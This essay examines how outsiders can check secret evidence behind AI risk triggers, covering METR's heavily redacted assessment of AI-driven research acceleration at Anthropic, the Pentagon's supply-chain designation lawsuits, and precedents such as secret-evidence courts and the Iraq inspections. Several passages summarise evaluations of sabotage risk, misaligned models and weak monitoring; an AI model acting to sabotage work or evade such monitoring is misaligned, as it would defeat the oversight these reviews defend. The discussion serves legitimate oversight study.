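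METR used both rights in the assessment. It says at the top that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

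Most high-access reviews lose much less information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can compare the two notices to see how much more trust the November assessment requires.

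### About twice as fast, give or take a lot

METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

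| Estimate | Speed-up | A year's progress, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgment, using redacted evidence too | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | 24 (16 to 36) |

The 95 percent interval understates the real margin of error because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and from assuming how the difficulty of benchmark questions varies. METR tried other assumptions about difficulty and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. All the estimates show some acceleration, though at 1.1 it would be barely noticeable.

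METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate how fast they rose later. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison with those developers' models misleading.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, which is the least certain number in the assessment, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

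Staff also voted in informal Slack polls using emoji reactions. In October, they said that the most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

The METR team was not unanimous on the main conclusion. That conclusion concerns tasks that are easy to grade, but open-ended research includes many that are not, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

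### What readers can still check

Anyone with enough money can run the benchmarks on Anthropic's released models, but those scores don't settle whether progress has lastingly accelerated. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR could include those scores in its graph, so readers can see how they affect the trend, but readers have to trust Anthropic that the scores are right.

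Later scores will provide another check. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, in a year they should have gained nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If 2026 was a one-off jump, their scores should fall short of that. This check comes too late to decide whether a trigger should fire now, but it would show whether to believe METR next time.

Readers have much less evidence about what might slow Anthropic down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important conclusion for anyone deciding whether to act, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how long METR spent examining the supply of chips, for example.

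The redacted evidence seems to have done little to narrow the estimate of the speed-up. METR writes that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant. METR's overall range, from 1.3 to 3, is also hardly narrower than the range from the published benchmark analysis. The redacted evidence may have been more useful for understanding the causes of the speed-up and what comes next.

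METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details, and added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

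### The dispute over a factor of two

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version of Anthropic's threshold. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

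In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic believed its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it was plausible the overall factor had exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that "roughly two" would have been more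 informative than "less than two".

A rough calculation shows why the wording matters. Suppose the true figure follows a bell curve centred on 1.97, with an invented standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that it exceeds 2 is 46 percent. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the centre is 1.8, the chance is still 25 percent. Both are far above 4.8 percent, the threshold for acting when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have guessed that the chance was close to zero.

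METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

Part of the trouble is that "twice as fast" can mean two things. In METR's October figures, progress is at twice the old rate and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than a doubling. On these figures, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if it tests overall progress with AI as the main cause, but not if AI must account for the whole doubling.

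The baseline is also debatable. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. The threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may have been higher than METR's baseline. If it was 20 percent higher, a speed-up of 2 on METR's scale would be about 1.7 on Anthropic's.

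In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra concluded from the published report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed of current models.

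Anthropic's policy allows either an observed or an expected speed-up as a basis, but the two need different checks. A reviewer can compare an observed speed-up with existing scores and dates. An expected speed-up depends on forecasts, which METR saw only in part and the public did not see. Anthropic could give METR its forecast now, including the scores it expects and when it expects them, so that METR could later publish how accurate the forecast was.

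The August report also shows how easily secrecy can hide a missed trigger. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described a central estimate just below two. If Anthropic had wanted to frighten people, it could just as accurately have published the private version's other remark, that the factor might well be above two. An outsider who saw only one of these statements could not have known that the same analysis supported both.

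An earlier reassurance from Anthropic was just as hard to check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump in ability that came with the first Mythos model, quotes the company as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research and not from AI assistance. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, and it called this both its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. METR later judged that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, which is at least compatible with Anthropic's explanation, but until then outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

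### How METR's reviews changed in a year

METR's early reviews tested Anthropic's arguments more than its facts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what was withheld from the public and judge whether the argument held up. But METR admitted at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. It also hoped that outsiders would later make their own assessments instead of only reviewing a developer's claims.

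In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and this time it could compare Anthropic's account of the model's abilities with its own measurements. It had already estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It also had early results from several unreleased tests (METR, 2026). To learn what happened inside the company, it still relied on documents that Anthropic chose to share.

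Anthropic revised the report during that review, so METR (2026) published one review of the February version and another of the March version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. This is a simple way to show readers whether a reviewer changed its mind because the company improved its argument.

The May 2026 review is the best example of what evaluators can find with access to the underlying data. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", an error nobody could have found from Anthropic's summary. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to reveal much.

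METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. By then it had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on. A headline that METR "agreed that the risk was very low" would have been true but would have left out that METR considered the company's evidence inadequate.

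METR also complained in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that speed-up. But in its May review, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep its internal tests, monitoring data and survey out of the public report.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of another part of the August risk report, where Anthropic argued that misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version led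 METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The November assessment went further than any of these, because METR chose the question and made its own estimate instead of grading Anthropic's argument. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like" access. If that includes the use of unreleased models, METR could go further still in future reviews by running the benchmarks itself.

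### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

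METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank cannot remove its supervisor for writing a harsh report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. He has backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would not depend on the company's goodwill.

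METR's record is a partial answer. An evaluator anxious to keep its access would probably not have called a client's evidence inadequate in May and far from adequate in October. The November finding is weaker evidence of courage. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it came as Anthropic prepared for its stock market debut, and some investors may welcome fast progress. But all three times, METR criticised the evidence and still agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would react if METR concluded that the company should stop training a model.

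Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks an auditor with such ties might have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

METR promises on its website to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it uses free tokens and access from them for both evaluations and its own research. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount a report, but it doesn't make evaluators less friendly with the people they are judging.

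Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than friendship. People at METR and Anthropic worry about many of the same dangers, so they could make the same mistakes, such as being too ready to believe that AI is about to transform research. The November result is some evidence against this. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have gone looking for one.

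METR's obligations to keep secrets also limit what outsiders can learn about METR. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions give a company less reason to refuse access. But the policy also covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies, and outsiders can't independently check whether METR has disclosed every relationship that matters.

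The objection that applies most directly to the November assessment comes from within METR. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written six weeks earlier and again in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. Cotra warned that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell competent evaluators from lenient ones, and companies can get away with choosing lenient ones. Cotra accepted that some redactions were unavoidable, but the November assessment falls well short of this standard because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative.

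A second evaluator would help, provided it saw the same records and wrote down its estimate before reading METR's. Anthropic says it is already working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several others. Readers would have had much better reason to believe METR's estimate of about two if another team, with different friends and assumptions, had reached a similar figure. An estimate of 1.2 would have been a reason to wait before drawing conclusions.

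Anthropic could also set an expiry date for its redactions. Its reason for redacting the evidence will weaken as other developers discover the same techniques, which may happen soon at the current pace. Publishing the evidence a year later would let other researchers see whether METR had interpreted it well, though it would not help anyone decide whether the trigger should have fired in November.

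## Giving courts and legislatures access to the evidence

METR saw Anthropic's records because Anthropic agreed to show them. Courts and legislatures depend less on such agreement because they can order people to produce evidence. A court can also overturn a decision that the evidence doesn't support. But a fair hearing normally lets each side answer the other's evidence, which a company can't do if it isn't allowed to read that evidence.

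### How courts handle secret evidence

Suppose a government bans a company's AI model because an informant says that a foreign group used it to attack a power station on 3 May. The company sues. Its servers were down all that day, so it could disprove the claim if it knew the date. But if the company learns the date, the foreign group may learn it too and identify the informant.

A judge can read the informant's report in private, without the company or its lawyers present. This protects the informant almost completely, but if the company has an alibi, it won't know to present it, and the judge won't know to ask about it.

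A private reading is still much better than none. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft, and the government refused to hand over the accident report, saying it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

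The US surveillance court, which approves wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists, shows the limits of hearing only one side. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused 11 of about 34,000 applications, though it made the government change many others. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four, and they could hardly have noticed facts that the FBI had left out.

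The government can give the company an unclassified summary of the evidence, such as "a source reports an attack on energy infrastructure in the spring". The company can then search its logs, but because the summary gives a season rather than a date, it has to search three months of them instead of one day. It also has to rely on wording chosen by its opponent. US criminal courts use such summaries under a 1980 law. After President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in 2014 that the company had a right to see and answer at least the unclassified evidence against it.

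Requiring a government to summarize its secret evidence can change the outcome of a case. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a trial, must be told enough of the case against them to answer it. The government then dropped the orders on at least two men instead of disclosing more. Outsiders can't tell whether those men were dangerous.

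**Cleared counsel.** The company's own lawyer can get a security clearance and read the full report, on the condition that they don't discuss it with the company. If the report cites a date, for example, the lawyer can't ask the company's engineers what happened that day.

Lawyers with security clearances have represented prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the government argued that its claims about one prisoner were reliable because they appeared in several documents. The D.C. Circuit replied that repeating a claim does not make it true, and ruled that the evidence did not justify treating the prisoner as an enemy combatant.

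But judges who could see the evidence were not always sceptical of it. Researchers at Seton Hall University's law school found that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases in which they challenged their detention. In July 2010, the D.C. Circuit told judges to weigh the government's evidence as a whole instead of rejecting it piece by piece. Prisoners won only 8 percent of the next 12 cases. The government's evidence may have been stronger in the later cases, but the drop suggests that the standard judges apply matters at least as much as whether they can see the evidence.

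In Britain, a government law officer appoints a **special advocate**, a security-cleared barrister who argues for the person who cannot see the evidence. The advocate can talk freely with that person before reading the secret material, but afterwards needs the court's permission, and the government can object. An advocate who did not ask our company about server failures before reading the material would find it hard to raise the subject later.

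Special advocates sometimes expose bad evidence. In 2006, one noticed that the government had linked the same false passport to two men in separate cases, and he noticed only because he happened to be acting in both. But in 2011 the advocates called closed hearings "inherently unfair" and complained that they had no practical way to call expert witnesses. In an AI case, a barrister could therefore have to argue technical questions, such as whether a computer worm runs, without an expert witness.

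Since 2015, the US surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers or technical experts as advisers when a case raises a new or important legal question. They can read classified material and argue against the government, but they do not represent the person under surveillance. In 2018, advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate. The court agreed, and a higher court largely upheld the decision. No adviser took part in the applications to surveil Carter Page.

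These cases show that a second reader can catch errors, but not how often, because most of the errors that nobody caught remain secret. For an AI trigger, it would probably help most to give the judge a technical adviser and the company a summary detailed enough for it to check its own records.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to keep contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

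Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that on 4 March, Anthropic received two letters making the designation official under two statutes, and had to challenge each in a different court. The older statute, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly and sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

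Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March without knowing the Pentagon's full reasons. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), it received the formal determination only on 19 March. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin called the record "slim" and found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum.

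Lin traced the memorandum's claims to their sources. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government offered nothing to rebut this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Michael had also written that Anthropic demanded an approval role in operations. He later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to one of the bans.

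Another claim was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The file did not show what the executive was worried about, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. In court, the government also cited an angry internal memo by Amodei. But the article that published the memo was dated 4 March in the government's own index, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and nothing suggested that Hegseth knew of the memo before then.

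The government's behaviour did not fit the alleged danger either. On 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had earlier threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the statute.

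Justice Department lawyers had argued at a hearing that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models. Lin also noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before using it, and that the file did not explain why those tests were insufficient.

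Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count as a risk? | An adversary's sabotage or subversion | Anyone's manipulation of a product, whatever the motive |
| Did the evidence support the designation? | No | Yes, there was "ample support" |
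| Did it matter that Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand? | Yes, it violated the company's rights | No, because Anthropic responded later and Hegseth still refused to change his mind |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the Pentagon have to do more to consider milder measures? | Yes, nothing in the file showed that it had considered any | No, it could choose a "clean break" |

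Both courts worked from Michael's memorandum, so their disagreement did not come from one having seen better evidence. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Under the broader one, the facts Lin had carefully examined hardly mattered. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic openly limits how customers may use them. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable would then count as a risk.

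Reading the evidence can't expose a false alarm if the legal threshold is broad enough. The majority did not need to decide whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything, and the Pentagon could prefer a supplier without such restrictions even if Anthropic was trustworthy. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but objected to the company being labeled a national security threat, which could drive away other customers.

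The majority also gave "more deference" to the Pentagon because the case involved national security, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. Judges have good reason to defer on some questions, such as how badly a failed AI system would disrupt a battle, because they don't know the answer and voters can't remove them if they get it wrong. But they are well qualified to check whether evidence supports a memorandum or whether a reason predates the decision. An essay in Just Security similarly argues that courts should defer if the Pentagon finds Claude unsuitable for sensitive military work, but less readily if the record suggests that the security reason is a pretext.

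The D.C. Circuit does not accept every Pentagon finding. In August, a different panel considered the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company. In an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), the panel reversed part of a ruling against DJI and sent the case back for further proceedings.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law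 stays in force.

The Pentagon could have made these challenges harder by keeping its determination secret. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes a clause that bars court review of some actions when the government limits disclosure, and identifies several ways Anthropic could get around it. Such a clause still gives officials a reason to withhold evidence, because doing so can prevent courts from reviewing their actions.

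### What Congress read before the Iraq vote

Legislators do not always read secret evidence when they can. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise war, any member could read the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, which was about 90 pages long, but only in person, without staff, in one of two guarded vaults on Capitol Hill. Dana Priest reported in The Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary, according to aides who looked after the copies. More than 20 senators told The Hill newspaper in 2007 that they had read the estimate, but by then the war was unpopular and few would have wanted to admit that they had not. Even on the higher count, most members voted without reading it.

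The CIA published a 25-page public version on 4 October, a week before the votes. It mentioned that some specialists thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the Energy Department's nuclear experts. It left out the Air Force's view that Iraq's small drones were probably not meant mainly for spreading germs. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version also suggested a greater biological threat to the United States itself than the classified version did.

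The public version also omitted the agencies' judgment that Saddam Hussein seemed, for the time being, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. The CIA declassified that judgment on 7 October, after Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the committee, pressed for it. Graham had read both versions and voted against the war. If more legislators had read the classified estimate, the result might have been the same, because in it the agencies were also confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But those legislators would at least have known which experts disagreed.

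Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to notify several congressional committees of a designation and explain the reasons. Hegseth sent the letters about Anthropic, but Lin found that they did not describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered. A committee could have asked about that omission as soon as the letters arrived, without waiting for a court.

### Requests for METR's unredacted report

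In Britain, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November assessment. Anthropic declined on 4 December 2026, saying that publishing the redacted material could speed up other developers. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

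Byrne's distinction is sound. Rivals learn nothing if a few members of Parliament read the report in private, and METR's staff have already read it without any reported leak. Anthropic's stated reason therefore better supports strict conditions on access than a refusal.

Anthropic has some reason to worry about leaks. In 2018, another Commons committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from an American businessman visiting London, then published about 250 pages that a California court had sealed, because it thought the public interest justified this. Having members read the report under supervision, without taking copies away, would reduce the risk. But few members of Congress went to read the classified intelligence estimate on Iraq in 2002, which suggests that busy politicians may not come. Two or three technically trained staff could help by reading the report first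 and telling members which pages matter.

If Anthropic refuses again, the committee can do little. Commons committees can order people in Britain to produce papers, but the House has few practical ways to punish anyone who refuses. In 2019, the House found the political adviser Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, and formally admonished him.

The US Congress has more power over an American company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and wants Congress to see the full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know and "really think". Such a subpoena could reach forecasts and internal disagreements that METR never saw. Congress could also subpoena other developers, so that Anthropic would not be penalized for giving METR access while its rivals kept their records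 closed.

The company would struggle to block a subpoena by suing the legislators. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of a chief executive's lawsuit against senators over a subpoena and contempt votes, according to a summary by Justia (2026). The court held that the Constitution protects such legislative acts from lawsuits, whatever the senators' motives.

The same protection makes leaks harder to punish. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it. A company that gives Congress its trade secrets therefore relies mostly on committee rules and members' restraint to keep them confidential.

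Congress also has few people who could interpret the records. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, though its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, now has a science and technology team. A committee could borrow staff from that team, or ask METR's researchers in a closed session what they concluded from each redacted page.

Partisanship is harder to fix. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so it can ignore an alarm that embarrasses its own president or pursue a company the president dislikes. If a company defies a subpoena, Congress often has to rely on the Justice Department to prosecute, and in Anthropic's case that department has been defending the government against the company in court. A request signed by the leading members of both parties would be harder to dismiss. It should cover evidence both for and against the danger, since a committee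 can choose documents that suit its view as easily as an agency can.

### Whistleblowers and inspectors general

A judge or legislator has to know that evidence exists before asking for it. In 2002 and 2003, some CIA officers doubted the Iraqi informant Curveball, but their doubts did not reach Congress before the war. Whistleblower channels let staff report such doubts without going through the managers who disagree with them.

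Since 1998, US intelligence staff and contractors have been able to take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to secret files. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

In 2019, an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received it weeks later, and only because Atkinson had told the committees that it existed. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, and in January 2025 he fired about 17 other inspectors general.

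Staff at AI companies have had less protection, partly because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and a company may have a dangerous model without breaking any law. In 2024, Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who assess serious safety risks at frontier developers if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

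That law is more useful for exposing missed dangers than false alarms. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous can use it, but one who thinks the company or the government has exaggerated a danger may have no complaint that qualifies as a report. A channel for AI triggers should accept both kinds of complaint.

A whistleblower may also be wrong or have seen only part of the evidence. An inspector general can check the claims by reading the whole file and interviewing the people involved, as one did for the Carter Page applications. The Commerce Department's inspector general could do the same for the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by comparing what officials knew on 12 June with what they told Anthropic. The findings would come too late to affect that order, but a classified report to Congress with a public summary could show whether officials had good grounds for it.

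## Testing the claim without revealing the secret

Sometimes an outsider can test a secret claim directly, without reading the evidence behind it. UN inspectors did this in Iraq for almost four months before the 2003 invasion. Their findings on Iraq's nuclear programme were right, but the invasion went ahead.

### The inspections in Iraq

Two teams of inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear work, and the UN commission UNMOVIC looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites and 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites. UNMOVIC gave no notice of its visits, and the United Nations (2003) reported no convincing evidence that Iraq had known about any of them in advance.

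The inspectors repeatedly asked governments for leads. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) notes that more information arrived towards the end but "remained limited". In 2004 the CIA admitted that it had not told the UN about 21 of the 105 sites it suspected most, although senior officials had said before the war that it had shared them all. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the BBC in June 2003 that his teams had found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies had suggested, and that none of the three held weapons of mass destruction.

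On 8 February, three days after Secretary of State Powell presented Curveball's claims to the Security Council, UN inspectors visited the site where Curveball said he had worked on mobile germ factories. They found the wall that satellites had photographed, and tests for germ agents came back negative.

Unlike analysts in Washington, the IAEA could also ask Iraq for its paperwork. To find out what the aluminium tubes were for, it collected design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and brought in experts who had manufactured centrifuges. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, presented *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Security Council on 7 March. It traces the tubes' specifications to measurements that Iraqi engineers took from a few imported rockets before 1987. The rocket project kept stalling, and each time a committee changed the tolerances.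 ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

The United States gave the IAEA copies of the documents about uranium from Niger on 4 February. The IAEA obtained real letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the documents. A month later, ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic". The IAEA added that the forgery did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

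Neither check required the IAEA to know how American intelligence had obtained its information.

### Why the invasion went ahead

The invasion began twelve days after ElBaradei's statement. Vice President Cheney had said on television on 16 March, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," and argued that the IAEA had a record of underestimating Iraq. The agency had indeed missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, but it now had documents, samples and site visits to support its conclusion, and Cheney did not explain what was wrong with them.

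The inspectors also could not supply the account of old weapons that the Security Council's resolution required from Iraq, which had poor records of destroying them. UNMOVIC admitted in its May 2003 report, summarised by the Arms Control Association, that the inspections had not shortened the list of unresolved issues. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of 72 banned missiles, but had held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested with scientists. People who expected Iraq to be hiding weapons could take all this as confirmation, and those who doubted it could cite the destroyed missiles as proof that inspections were working.

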